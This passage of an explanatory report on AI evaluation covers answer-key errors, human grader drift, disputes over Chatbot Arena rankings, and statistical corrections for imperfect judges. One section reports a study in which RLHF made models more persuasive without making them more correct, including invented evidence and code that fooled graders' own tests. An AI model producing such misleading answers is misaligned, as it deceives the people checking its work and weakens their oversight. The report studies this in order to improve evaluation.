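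After this criticism, Phan and colleagues revised their paper and reported their own check, which put the rate at 18%. They noted that the rate rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert counts against a question, a standard they considered close to FutureHouse's. Much of the disagreement is thus about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong. Even 18% is high for questions at the edge of what models can do, and neither figure covers the questions in mathematics or history. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that had passed its checks.

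### Facts and websites that change

A key can also start out right and become wrong, as many answers did in the factual benchmarks that Jiang, Chang and colleagues checked. Expired facts are more likely to change a ranking than the errors in FrontierMath, because they lower some good models' scores more than others. Suppose a fifth of a benchmark's questions are time-sensitive and half of their stored answers have expired, so 10% of the key is out of date. On those questions, an older model that gives the old answers gains 10 percentage points over a newer model that gives the current ones. An answer that was wrong from the start rarely raises a model's score unless the model has memorised it.

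Test suites can also become outdated, even when no fact has changed. OSWorld tests whether AI agents can operate ordinary computer programs, and some of its tasks use live websites. The grading program checks for particular elements in a page's code. When the websites' owners redesigned their pages, the program could no longer find those elements and marked successful work as failed, which led to a 28% underestimate of performance on the tasks that use Chrome. SWE-bench scores may also depend on the evaluator's computer setup, because tests can fail under some operating systems or Python versions.

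### How stronger models reveal errors in the key

People found several of these errors only after models had become good at the benchmark. Once a model is usually right, the items it repeatedly fails are worth rechecking, and there are few enough for people to check by hand.

Stronger models can also do some of the checking, such as working through a proof, running a test suite or searching the literature for a conflicting result. OpenAI notes that such checks were previously too expensive to do on a large scale. So far, in both SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, people have later found more faults than the AI reviews did.

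An AI reviewer that shares a mistake with the models being graded may flag a correct entry, and someone who trusts the flag will replace the right answer with a common wrong one. Scores would then rise, just as they do after a real correction. Epoch had people review the problems before it changed any scores, so it didn't rely on the flags alone.

The choice of items to check introduces a second bias. Auditors who examine only the items that models fail will mostly find errors that made scores too low, so their corrections will mostly raise scores. They will miss tests that pass bad code unless they also check a sample of the answers marked correct.

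## How human graders and expert panels go wrong

People usually settle disputes about AI judges and answer keys. Mathematicians decided whether Omni-Judge or GPT-5 mini had misgraded GPT-5, engineers decided which SWE-bench tests were unfair, and physicians' grades are the standard for checking GPT-4.1 as a judge on HealthBench. If someone doubts these people's judgments, often the only remaining check is to ask other people with more time. Experts also make mistakes, and their vetting missed many flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

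Human graders can also drift while their instructions stay the same. They get tired, get used to better systems or start using AI to do the grading, and new graders join with different standards. The answers they grade also change, and may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

### How exam boards catch rater drift

Testing companies have the same problem with raters, the people who mark students' written answers. A severe rater gives lower marks than other raters would for the same work. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) calls a change in severity over time "rater severity drift". Some raters stay stable, while others change gradually.

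One way to detect drift is to give raters some responses that already have a known score. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, analysed English tests that about 1.7 million American students took in 2017. Experts had already scored 5% of the responses, and the scoring software mixed these in with the rest so that raters couldn't pick them out. Two raters also scored 15% of responses independently, and supervisors rechecked the work of any rater whose results looked odd.

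In total, 1,329 raters gave 644,670 scores to the hidden responses. On a scale from 0 to 2, the scores were off by 0.15 on average, equivalent to one point on about every seventh response. The raters as a group did not become more or less accurate over time, but individual raters' accuracy varied significantly from day to day, which an average for the whole panel would not have shown.

Testing programmes mix expert-scored responses in with the ordinary ones, without telling raters which they are, to check whether raters still agree with the experts. They also have current raters rescore old papers to compare this year's marking with last year's. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) examine this method, called trend scoring, in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*.

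Statisticians can estimate severity from ordinary scores too. In the family of models that Uto extends, when rater *r* marks the work of person *j* at time *t*,

log (chance of score *k* / chance of score *k* − 1) = 1.7 × (*θ*ⱼ − *β*ᵣₜ − *d*ₖ)

where *θ* is the person's ability, *β* is the rater's severity at that time, and *d* is how hard it is to get from one score to the next. Suppose a rater is equally likely to give a response 1 or 2, and the rater's severity then rises by 0.5. The odds of a 2 against a 1 fall from even to about 0.43 to 1, so the response gets the higher of those two marks about 30% of the time instead of 50%. Uto's version lets a rater's severity in one session depend on the session before, which suits gradual drift. But if all the raters become harsher together, the new scores look just as they would if the students' work had become worse. Rescoring old papers can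 separate the two.

Fatigue can make human graders less accurate over a long shift. In *A Study on the Impact of Fatigue on Human Raters When Scoring Speaking Responses*, Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) assigned 72 raters of a spoken English test to four working patterns. The raters scored about 14,000 recordings, of which 5,446 had a known score. Those on shorter shifts or shorter sessions were, on average, more accurate, consistent and productive. The best results came from a six-hour shift split into three two-hour sessions.

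With enough supervision, drift can have very little total effect on scores. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises a 2019 journal article on one testing programme, in which essay raters became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. The company sells scoring services and employs Palermo, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its raters also had training, a qualifying test and constant monitoring, which AI evaluations don't always provide.

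### Voters who came to expect more

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the site's records to find out whether people's standards change while the models stay the same. They kept only votes on pairs of fixed-version models, which left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

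When voters compared the same two models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an overall average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs of models had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare the two years directly. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. A change in who was voting could have caused this, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu also followed individual voters.

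| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all voters | 1.71 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair of models | 2.30 |
| New voters' first votes, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Returning voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the prompt's language, subject, difficulty and length. But the adjustment relies on tags because the records contain no prompt text. The records also identify voters by internet address, which several people can share.

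Voters' choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change, while "both are bad" rose by about 14 points in seven and a half months. The stronger model's share had fallen during 2023, when the site had few votes. A ranking based on such choices would have stayed reliable, but a chart of how often people found the answers acceptable would have been badly misleading. Across the whole site, "both are bad" went from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023.

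The later voters may have wanted more from an answer, or they may have noticed faults that they used to miss. The votes don't show which, so it's unclear whether the later voters were less accurate. If the target is a fixed level of quality and voters demanded more, they developed a negative gap. If they had been overlooking errors and stopped, the gap got smaller. Either way, an acceptance rate from 2023 means something different from the same rate in 2024. The shift was similar across models. For each model, Chen and colleagues estimated the shift from votes on the other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

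### Answers that persuade without being right

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people approve of, or that a reward model predicts they would approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes a model's answers more correct or only more convincing. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could measure approval and correctness separately.

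In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Graders had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, graders had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program in Python. Each person saw a question only once and didn't know whether the answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

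| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from people's verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The gap between the graders' approval rate and the true success rate therefore grew by nearly as much as approval did, although the graders' instructions and time limits stayed the same. In the first reading experiment, the graders' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance for a choice between two answers.

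The graders used the full three minutes on the reading task, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. After RLHF, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, a grader took made-up statistics in an argument about academic publishing as support for the wrong answer. The programs were also harder to read, so graders relied more on the few tests they wrote themselves, which faulty programs now passed more often. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, against 58.3% for the earlier program, but it was the only one of the two to pass every test the grader wrote.

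A further experiment supports the view that the flawed reward caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it did become more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

These results come from older models with 7 billion parameters, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. Three minutes is also too short to read the whole passage carefully, and graders with more time might have been misled less often. Later cases, such as the errors that FrontierMath's reviewers missed, show that competent people motivated to find the right answer can still miss it, though they don't show that training made wrong answers more persuasive.

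### Graders who use AI themselves

Evaluators hire people partly to get a view that is independent of AI. But people paid by the task can earn more by having a chatbot do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise research abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and a program that recognises AI text.

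A follow-up in July 2023 moved the task to Prolific, a marketplace researchers use for surveys and experiments. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI. They then tested ways to prevent this with 720 more workers. Estimated use fell from 27.6% without restrictions to 15.9% when the instructions directly told workers not to use AI and the abstract was shown as an image, so its text couldn't be copied. Asking workers afterwards was unreliable, because only 11 of the 31 who had left clear signs of AI use admitted it.

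These estimates are from 2023, and chatbots can now read images as easily as text, so the estimates don't show how common the practice is today. They also come from a summarising task, and AI writes summaries quickly. A grader who only clicks one of two buttons has less to gain from using AI, but the temptation for an expert writing a long review with reasons may be closer to that in the summarising task.

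If graders secretly used AI, their panel would look better on the usual checks. Suppose an AI judge agrees with unaided people 70% of the time, and 10% of the panel's labels come from that judge. Measured agreement would be 73% (0.9 × 70% + 10%). If the judge's share of the labels rose to 30%, agreement would rise to 79%, although neither the judge nor any unaided grader had improved. The panel may also seem more reliable, because AI answers resemble one another. In the Prolific study, summaries that the detector classed as AI-written scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for the others.

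The AI-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the others did (40.1% against 31.2%). Among summaries that seemed to be human, those from workers who had been told directly not to use AI kept fewer keywords than the rest. An evaluator might reasonably allow AI if they only want good summaries, but not if they want to check an AI judge against people.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

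Chatbot Arena's graders are whoever visits the site, and they write their own prompts, so both the graders and the prompts change over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, while the share in all languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% by January 2025. If a model beats its rival on 60% of English prompts but only 45% of others, the growth in non-English prompts alone lowers its win rate from 56.4% to 53.5%.

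Arena's scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength *π* and sets the chance that *i* beats *j* at

*πᵢ* / (*πᵢ* + *πⱼ*).

Arena can rank two models that were never compared directly by using opponents they share, but this assumes that conditions stay the same. If a model is removed before the Russian prompts arrive, its score comes from a different test than the scores of the models that remain. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had entirely or almost entirely stopped showing voters 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

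Singh and colleagues' most serious charge concerned private testing. Arena let companies enter unreleased models under false names, see the scores and publish only the ones they wanted. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Since every score contains some luck, the best of many scores is likely to be too high. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models scoring in between.

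Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter several variants, and that the two scores were within each other's margin of error. It estimated the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said this effect would shrink as new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, though their paper gives about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that such numbers depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had to choose.

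Arena's figure for luck is plausible. The best of 50 identical models should score about 2.25 standard errors above their average, or about 11 points if the standard error is 5 points. The effect is larger with fewer votes. The identical copies had standard errors of roughly 10 points, so the best of 10 copies would gain about 15 points.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about what the score should measure. Variants of a model do differ, and Arena says that helping a company find its best one is part of a benchmark's job. That is fair if the score is meant to measure what Arena's voters like. If readers take it as a measure of general ability, picking the voters' favourite from 27 variants widens the gap between the score and that ability, as repeated selection against an AI judge does. In the case of Llama 4, for example, Arena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that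 Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, which the companies could use for training. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models, saying the true share was 40.9%. Nearly all of the difference comes from how the paper categorizes models. It gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with public weights, which together come close to Arena's figure.

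To measure the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model on different proportions of it. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts. The version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, though its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena pointed out that an AI judge, rather than people, had graded ArenaHard, so the gain can't be treated as a gain on Arena itself. But the result still suggests that training on Arena data builds skills specific to Arena's kind of prompt.

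Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and Arena was defending its own product. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy as of April 2026, adopts some of the suggestions. Arena promises to publish a list of retired models and to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Companies that publish a score before release must confirm in writing that they will release the same model. They may still test several variants privately without publishing every result.

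Small leads on such rankings deserve little weight. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) describes earlier work in which a few hundred rigged votes out of 1.7 million significantly changed the top of Arena's ranking.

### What a single expert label hides

Careful, qualified and honest experts still disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed 60,896 grades by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion, usually with two grades per pair. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. The rate was 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty, 25.8% for emergency referrals and 30.0% for seeking more context.

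Physicians passed 77% of the answers, so two who graded at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. After correcting for chance, the physicians' actual agreement is a kappa of roughly 0.36. If one physician's grades were used as the answer key, a colleague would reverse many of them.

The 71% agreement among *GDPval*'s experts can be turned into a rough accuracy. Assume that one piece of work is truly better, that each expert picks it with probability *p*, and that experts' mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree with probability

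*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

which equals 0.71 when *p* is about 0.82. *GDPval* also reports that an experimental AI grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, "only 5% below" the experts' own figure. Under the same assumptions, it would be right about 75% of the time and make over 40% more mistakes than an expert.

The assumptions may be wrong, however. If experts share a bias, such as a preference for polished formatting, they will agree more often than they are right. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with one another (0.63) than with whether the program worked (0.49). For some work, neither version is better. The UK Supreme Court's judgment on LIBOR allowed for a range of honest answers, and two reports for a client may likewise suit different reasonable tastes. Keeping each expert's vote shows whether the experts split three to two or agreed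 unanimously, which a label of "A is better" does not.

### What helps people grade well

Panels are still worth having because people can recognise a good answer that is missing from the answer key, and evaluators can improve the conditions in which panels work. A good start is to choose graders by testing how well they grade. Palermo found that raters' results on the qualifying test predicted their later accuracy, while general experience and education did not.

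Hiding the names of the systems prevents graders from favouring a brand. Arena and GDPval both do this, but neither compared blind with open grading, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Blinding doesn't protect against persuasive errors or changing standards, since these problems arose even though Wen and colleagues' graders and Arena's voters were blind. Graders also need to have no stake in the result, unlike the banks on LIBOR's panel. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* notes that staff at a trial site may inflate patients' scores, and discusses raters who work remotely and independently of the site.

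Having experts judge independently before they discuss a case can help a lot. If each expert is right 82% of the time, as in the GDPval calculation, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. That gain depends on the experts making different mistakes. It shrinks if they confer before voting or consult the same chatbot, and it disappears if they share every mistake.

More time helps graders find errors, but it doesn't settle differences of taste or priority. In Wen and colleagues' study, three to five people working without a time limit set the answers to the reading questions. Graders given three minutes were wrong over 40% of the time, even before the model was trained with RLHF. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the untimed readers' verdict counts as correct by definition. GDPval's experts took over an hour per comparison and still disagreed on 29% of them.

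Tools that look for errors are promising, and an AI-assisted review found faults in FrontierMath that mathematicians had missed. Their effect on ordinary graders is less certain. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run tests, but the tests they wrote were too few and too simple to keep them from being misled. Researchers have also proposed AI systems that write tests, criticise an answer or debate both sides of it, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most such work had not tested these systems on subtle, misleading errors. A tool can also bias the panel towards its own verdicts. If graders record a verdict before and after seeing the tool's advice, the evaluator can count how often the advice changed their minds and check a sample of those changes to see whether the tool was right.

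## Measuring a reference's error with fresh labels

Judges, answer keys and panels go wrong for different reasons, but an evaluator can measure their errors in the same way. In a fresh audit, people take a random sample of the outputs the reference is currently grading, regrade them by a slower and more trustworthy method, and compare the two sets of grades. The average difference estimates the reference's average error, and subtracting it from the headline score corrects it. Each audit measures the error only at the time of the audit, so detecting drift requires repeated audits.

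### Running the audit

The evaluator should write down what counts as correct before grading begins, because an evaluator who decides after seeing the results can pick the definition that gives the best score. "Correct" code could mean code that passes the tests, does what the user wanted, or would satisfy the project's maintainers, and the reference's error will differ for each definition. If experts reasonably disagree, the evaluator could use the majority verdict of three experts or, for a medical question, the share of qualified physicians who would accept the answer.

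The sample has to be drawn at random from the outputs behind the headline score, with the same mix of systems, prompts and dates. Checking only failures is a good way to find faults, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed, but it can't give the average error. The auditors should not see the reference's verdicts or the systems' names. An auditor who has just read a judge's fluent explanation of why an answer passes is likely to grade that answer more leniently.

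The better method must also be independent of the reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) discloses a case where the method was only partly independent. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in its test suite, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Every agent and judge in the work also came from one model family, so for most of the suite, high agreement could mean either that the judge was right or that two models had made the same mistake.

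Auditors make mistakes too, and a larger sample doesn't remove them. If they wrongly pass 4% of outputs and never wrongly fail one, the corrected score will be 4 points too high whether they grade 400 outputs or 40,000. Having two people grade each item and a third settle disagreements helps, provided they don't share a blind spot. Saving the outputs, labels and graders' reasons is also worthwhile. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade AI on executive decisions, notes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers and that the original experts become harder to reach over time.

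### Agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a judge passes 8,000 of 10,000 outputs, and auditors regrade a random 400.

| | Auditors pass | Auditors fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 284 | 36 | 320 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 296 | 104 | 400 |

The judge was too generous on 36 outputs (9%) and too harsh on 12 (3%), so the gap is +6 points. Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the two verdicts match:

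raw agreement = (284 + 68) / 400 = 88%.

Cohen's kappa adjusts this for luck. With *pₒ* for the raw agreement and *pₑ* for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

kappa = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*).

The judge passes 80% of the sample and the auditors pass 74%, so chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.26 = 0.644, and kappa is 0.66.

Neither number gives the direction of the judge's mistakes. For that, an evaluator needs two separate rates:

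sensitivity = share of right answers that the judge passes = 284 / 296 = 96%

specificity = share of wrong answers that the judge fails = 68 / 104 = 65%.

This judge agrees with the auditors 88% of the time but catches only 65% of the wrong answers. The second figure matters far more if the evaluation is meant to catch dangerous medical advice.

Kappa also depends on how good the graded systems are, which is a drawback for anyone following a judge over time. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% has a raw agreement of 92.5% and a kappa of 0.85 when half of the answers are right. When 95% are right, raw agreement rises to about 94.8% but kappa falls to 0.61, even though the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed.

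Norman and colleagues compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges in a study of about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 points for every judge. The average difference was about 24 points on JudgeBench, whose labels record whether an answer is objectively correct, and about 10 on RewardBench, a set of preferred and rejected answers.

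Chance agreement explains the gap between raw agreement and kappa on RewardBench. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so a judge with 94% raw agreement should have a kappa of 0.88, which is what GPT-5.4 got. Chance explains only part of the gap of 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench. People could also call a tie there, and if the three verdicts were equally common, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, but the best judge had 0.51. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. The raw figure therefore made the judges look much better than they were at reproducing all of the human verdicts.

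The study gives another reason not to rely on someone else's agreement figure. Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts people's preferences well may be poor at telling whether an answer is correct. Evaluators can only find out by auditing the kind of output they want to grade.

### Testing whether a judge notices what matters

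If an audit contains few examples of the mistake an evaluator worries about most, the evaluator can create some by editing outputs, as Chen and colleagues did with scientific claims. The seven judges they tested gave stable judgments under harmless edits but missed about two thirds of the consequential ones.

To decide which edits should change the verdict, three people independently labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. Some edits made a claim cover more cases, for example by turning "some" into "all". Others made it more certain, for example by deleting "may". The AI judges reacted to 38% of the edits that broadened a claim and 26% of those that made it more certain. For edits that removed a hedge, the rate was only 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best overall, reacting to 56% of the edits.

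Most of the seven were small or inexpensive models, so stronger judges may do better. A judge might also detect an edit but give the same grade because the scale is too coarse. But a raw agreement figure would not have revealed this weakness, and the test is easy to repeat. An evaluator can take 50 good answers, have a specialist put one serious mistake in each, and count how many the judge catches. The specialist should also make 50 harmless changes of wording, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would appear to catch every mistake.

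Public test sets can also make judges look better than they are in another way. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer is right on 59.7% of RewardBench pairs. A judge's score on RewardBench is more informative when compared with the score of a simple rule like that than with 50%.

### Correcting the headline score

Many evaluators skip the correction. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or adjust it with rules of thumb, such as combining the verdicts from several prompts. Adjusting for a bias that is only suspected can do harm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove the influence of length from a judge's rankings of summaries. People had in fact rated the longer summaries in that set higher, and the share of the best summaries that the method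 recovered fell from 52% to 43%.

With audit labels, nobody has to guess the cause of the error. The corrected pass rate is

corrected rate = judge's pass rate on all outputs − average of (*r* − *t*) in the audit,

where *r* is the judge's verdict and *t* the auditors', each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In the example, this is 80% − (9% − 3%) = 74%. Statisticians call the method prediction-powered inference, because it combines many cheap predictions (the judge's verdicts) with a few trustworthy labels.

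The 74% needs a margin of error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a formula for the variance that amounts to

standard error = √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (*g* + *h* − (*g* − *h*)²)/*n* ].

Here *p* is the judge's pass rate on *N* outputs, *n* is the number of audited outputs, and *g* and *h* are the shares on which the judge was too generous and too harsh. The numbers from the example give

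√[ 0.80 × 0.20 / 10,000 + (0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) / 400 ] = 0.0175.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.4 points, so the true pass rate is probably between 70.6% and 77.4%. (The formula treats the 400 outputs as separate from the 10,000, but at these sizes it hardly matters if they overlap.)

An evaluator who used only the 400 labels would also get 74%, but with a margin of 4.3 points. The judge's verdicts help show whether the sample was unusually good or bad. If the 400 outputs happened to be unusually good, the judge would probably pass more than 80% of them. The labels alone would then overstate the true rate. But the correction uses only the difference between the judge and the auditors, which depends less on which outputs were sampled.

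A refinement called PPI++ lets the evaluator choose how much to rely on the judge:

corrected rate = auditors' pass rate + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on all outputs − judge's pass rate in the audit).

With *λ* = 1 this is the same correction as before, and with *λ* = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value in the example is about 0.71, which reduces the margin to 3.2 points. If a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the best value is close to 0, so a bad judge does little damage.

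In both versions, the audit's size limits the precision. If the judge graded a million outputs instead of 10,000, the margin of the basic correction would shrink only from 3.4 to 3.3 points. Auditing 1,600 outputs instead of 400 would reduce it to about 1.8 points.

The way auditors choose the 400 outputs can also distort the correction. Suppose they regrade 200 passes and 200 fails to see enough of both. At the error rates in the table, they will find about 23 undeserved passes and 30 undeserved fails. A simple average then puts the gap at about −2 points, so a judge that is too generous by 6 points looks slightly harsh. To fix this, the evaluator has to weight each group by its share of all outputs. Passes make up 80% of outputs, and 11.25% of them are undeserved, which adds 9 points to the gap. Fails make up the other 20%, and 15% of them are undeserved, which subtracts 3 points and leaves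 a gap of +6.

It is also risky to choose each new item based on earlier results, for example by sending the auditors more items when two systems look close. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications of the method to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the preferences observed so far. The formula above doesn't allow for such choices, though newer versions of the method do.

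### Using old error rates on new systems

Some evaluators want to label once and reuse the result, which requires a different correction. If *θ* is the true pass rate, the judge's expected pass rate is

*p* = *θ* × sensitivity + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for *θ* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

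On the 400 audited outputs it also gives 74%, but its margin is about 4.9 points, which is wider than the margin from the labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that in large samples this estimator always has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference.

Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that it remains valid when the graded systems' pass rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. The earlier judge, with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, reports 52.5% for a system that is right half the time and 78% for one that is right 80% of the time. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but the gap changes from +2.5 points to −2. Subtracting the first system's gap from the second system's score would give 75.5%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct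 80%.

But error rates often do change. Suppose an evaluator measured the same 95% and 90% on an old model. A new model writes more convincing wrong answers, so the judge now catches only 75% of them. If the new model's true pass rate is 70%, the judge will report

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 74%.

The evaluator then applies the old rates:

(0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 75.3%.

The "corrected" score is further from the truth than the raw one, and the calculation gives no sign of this. With the current specificity, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.75 − 1) = 70%. Evaluators therefore need to measure the error rates on current outputs, including outputs from each new model they grade.

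Even two models of the same period can need separate error rates. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Gemma 3's true lead in biology was 4.8 points. The table shows Fiedler's results with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 (points) | 95% interval |
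|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made a real lead look like a large deficit, with an interval far from the true value. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma 3 than Qwen 2.5. Fiedler measures this with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1 and equals 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Since *J* is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, a small value greatly magnifies the effect of any mistake in the error rates.

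PPI++ at least identified the right leader, but it made the lead three times too large, and its interval also missed the true value. When *J* is that low, it is sensible to claim less or find a better judge. Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for every model and the difference between models. Even a small difference does not guarantee that models can safely share error rates. In mathematics, where the two models were almost tied, the differences in *J* were small enough to be due to chance, yet sharing error rates still made Gemma 3 look 8.9 points worse.

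### How many labels a judge can save

In the worked example, 400 labels and a judge were as precise as about 630 labels without one. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how large this saving can be. They proved that no unbiased correction can multiply the value of the labels by more than

1 / (1 − *ρ*²),

where *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then showed that *ρ*² is at most one half when the judge is no better than the model it grades. The limit is then 2, so even unlimited free verdicts from the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

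A simple case shows where the limit comes from. A model is right on 95% of its answers, and a judge grades 95% of them correctly. At best, the judge fails all the wrong answers (5% of the total) and another 5% that are right. Half of the answers it fails are then right, and only the auditors can tell which. Here *ρ*² is 0.47, and each label is worth 1.9 labels without the judge.

A judge can also be useless despite high agreement. If it passed 95% of this model's answers at random, it would agree with the truth 90.5% of the time and have a gap of zero, yet its verdicts would save no labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can have a gap anywhere from −10 to +10 points, and that the gap can differ between systems. Knowing only that agreement is 90%, an evaluator could be sure which of two systems is better only if their true scores were more than 20 points apart.

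The factor-of-two limit assumes that verdicts are either right or wrong, that the auditors label a uniform random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased. It also assumes that the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% and no higher than the model's true score. That last condition fits a new model that is better than any available judge, but not tasks where checking is much easier than answering. The saving can be larger on those tasks. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of four.

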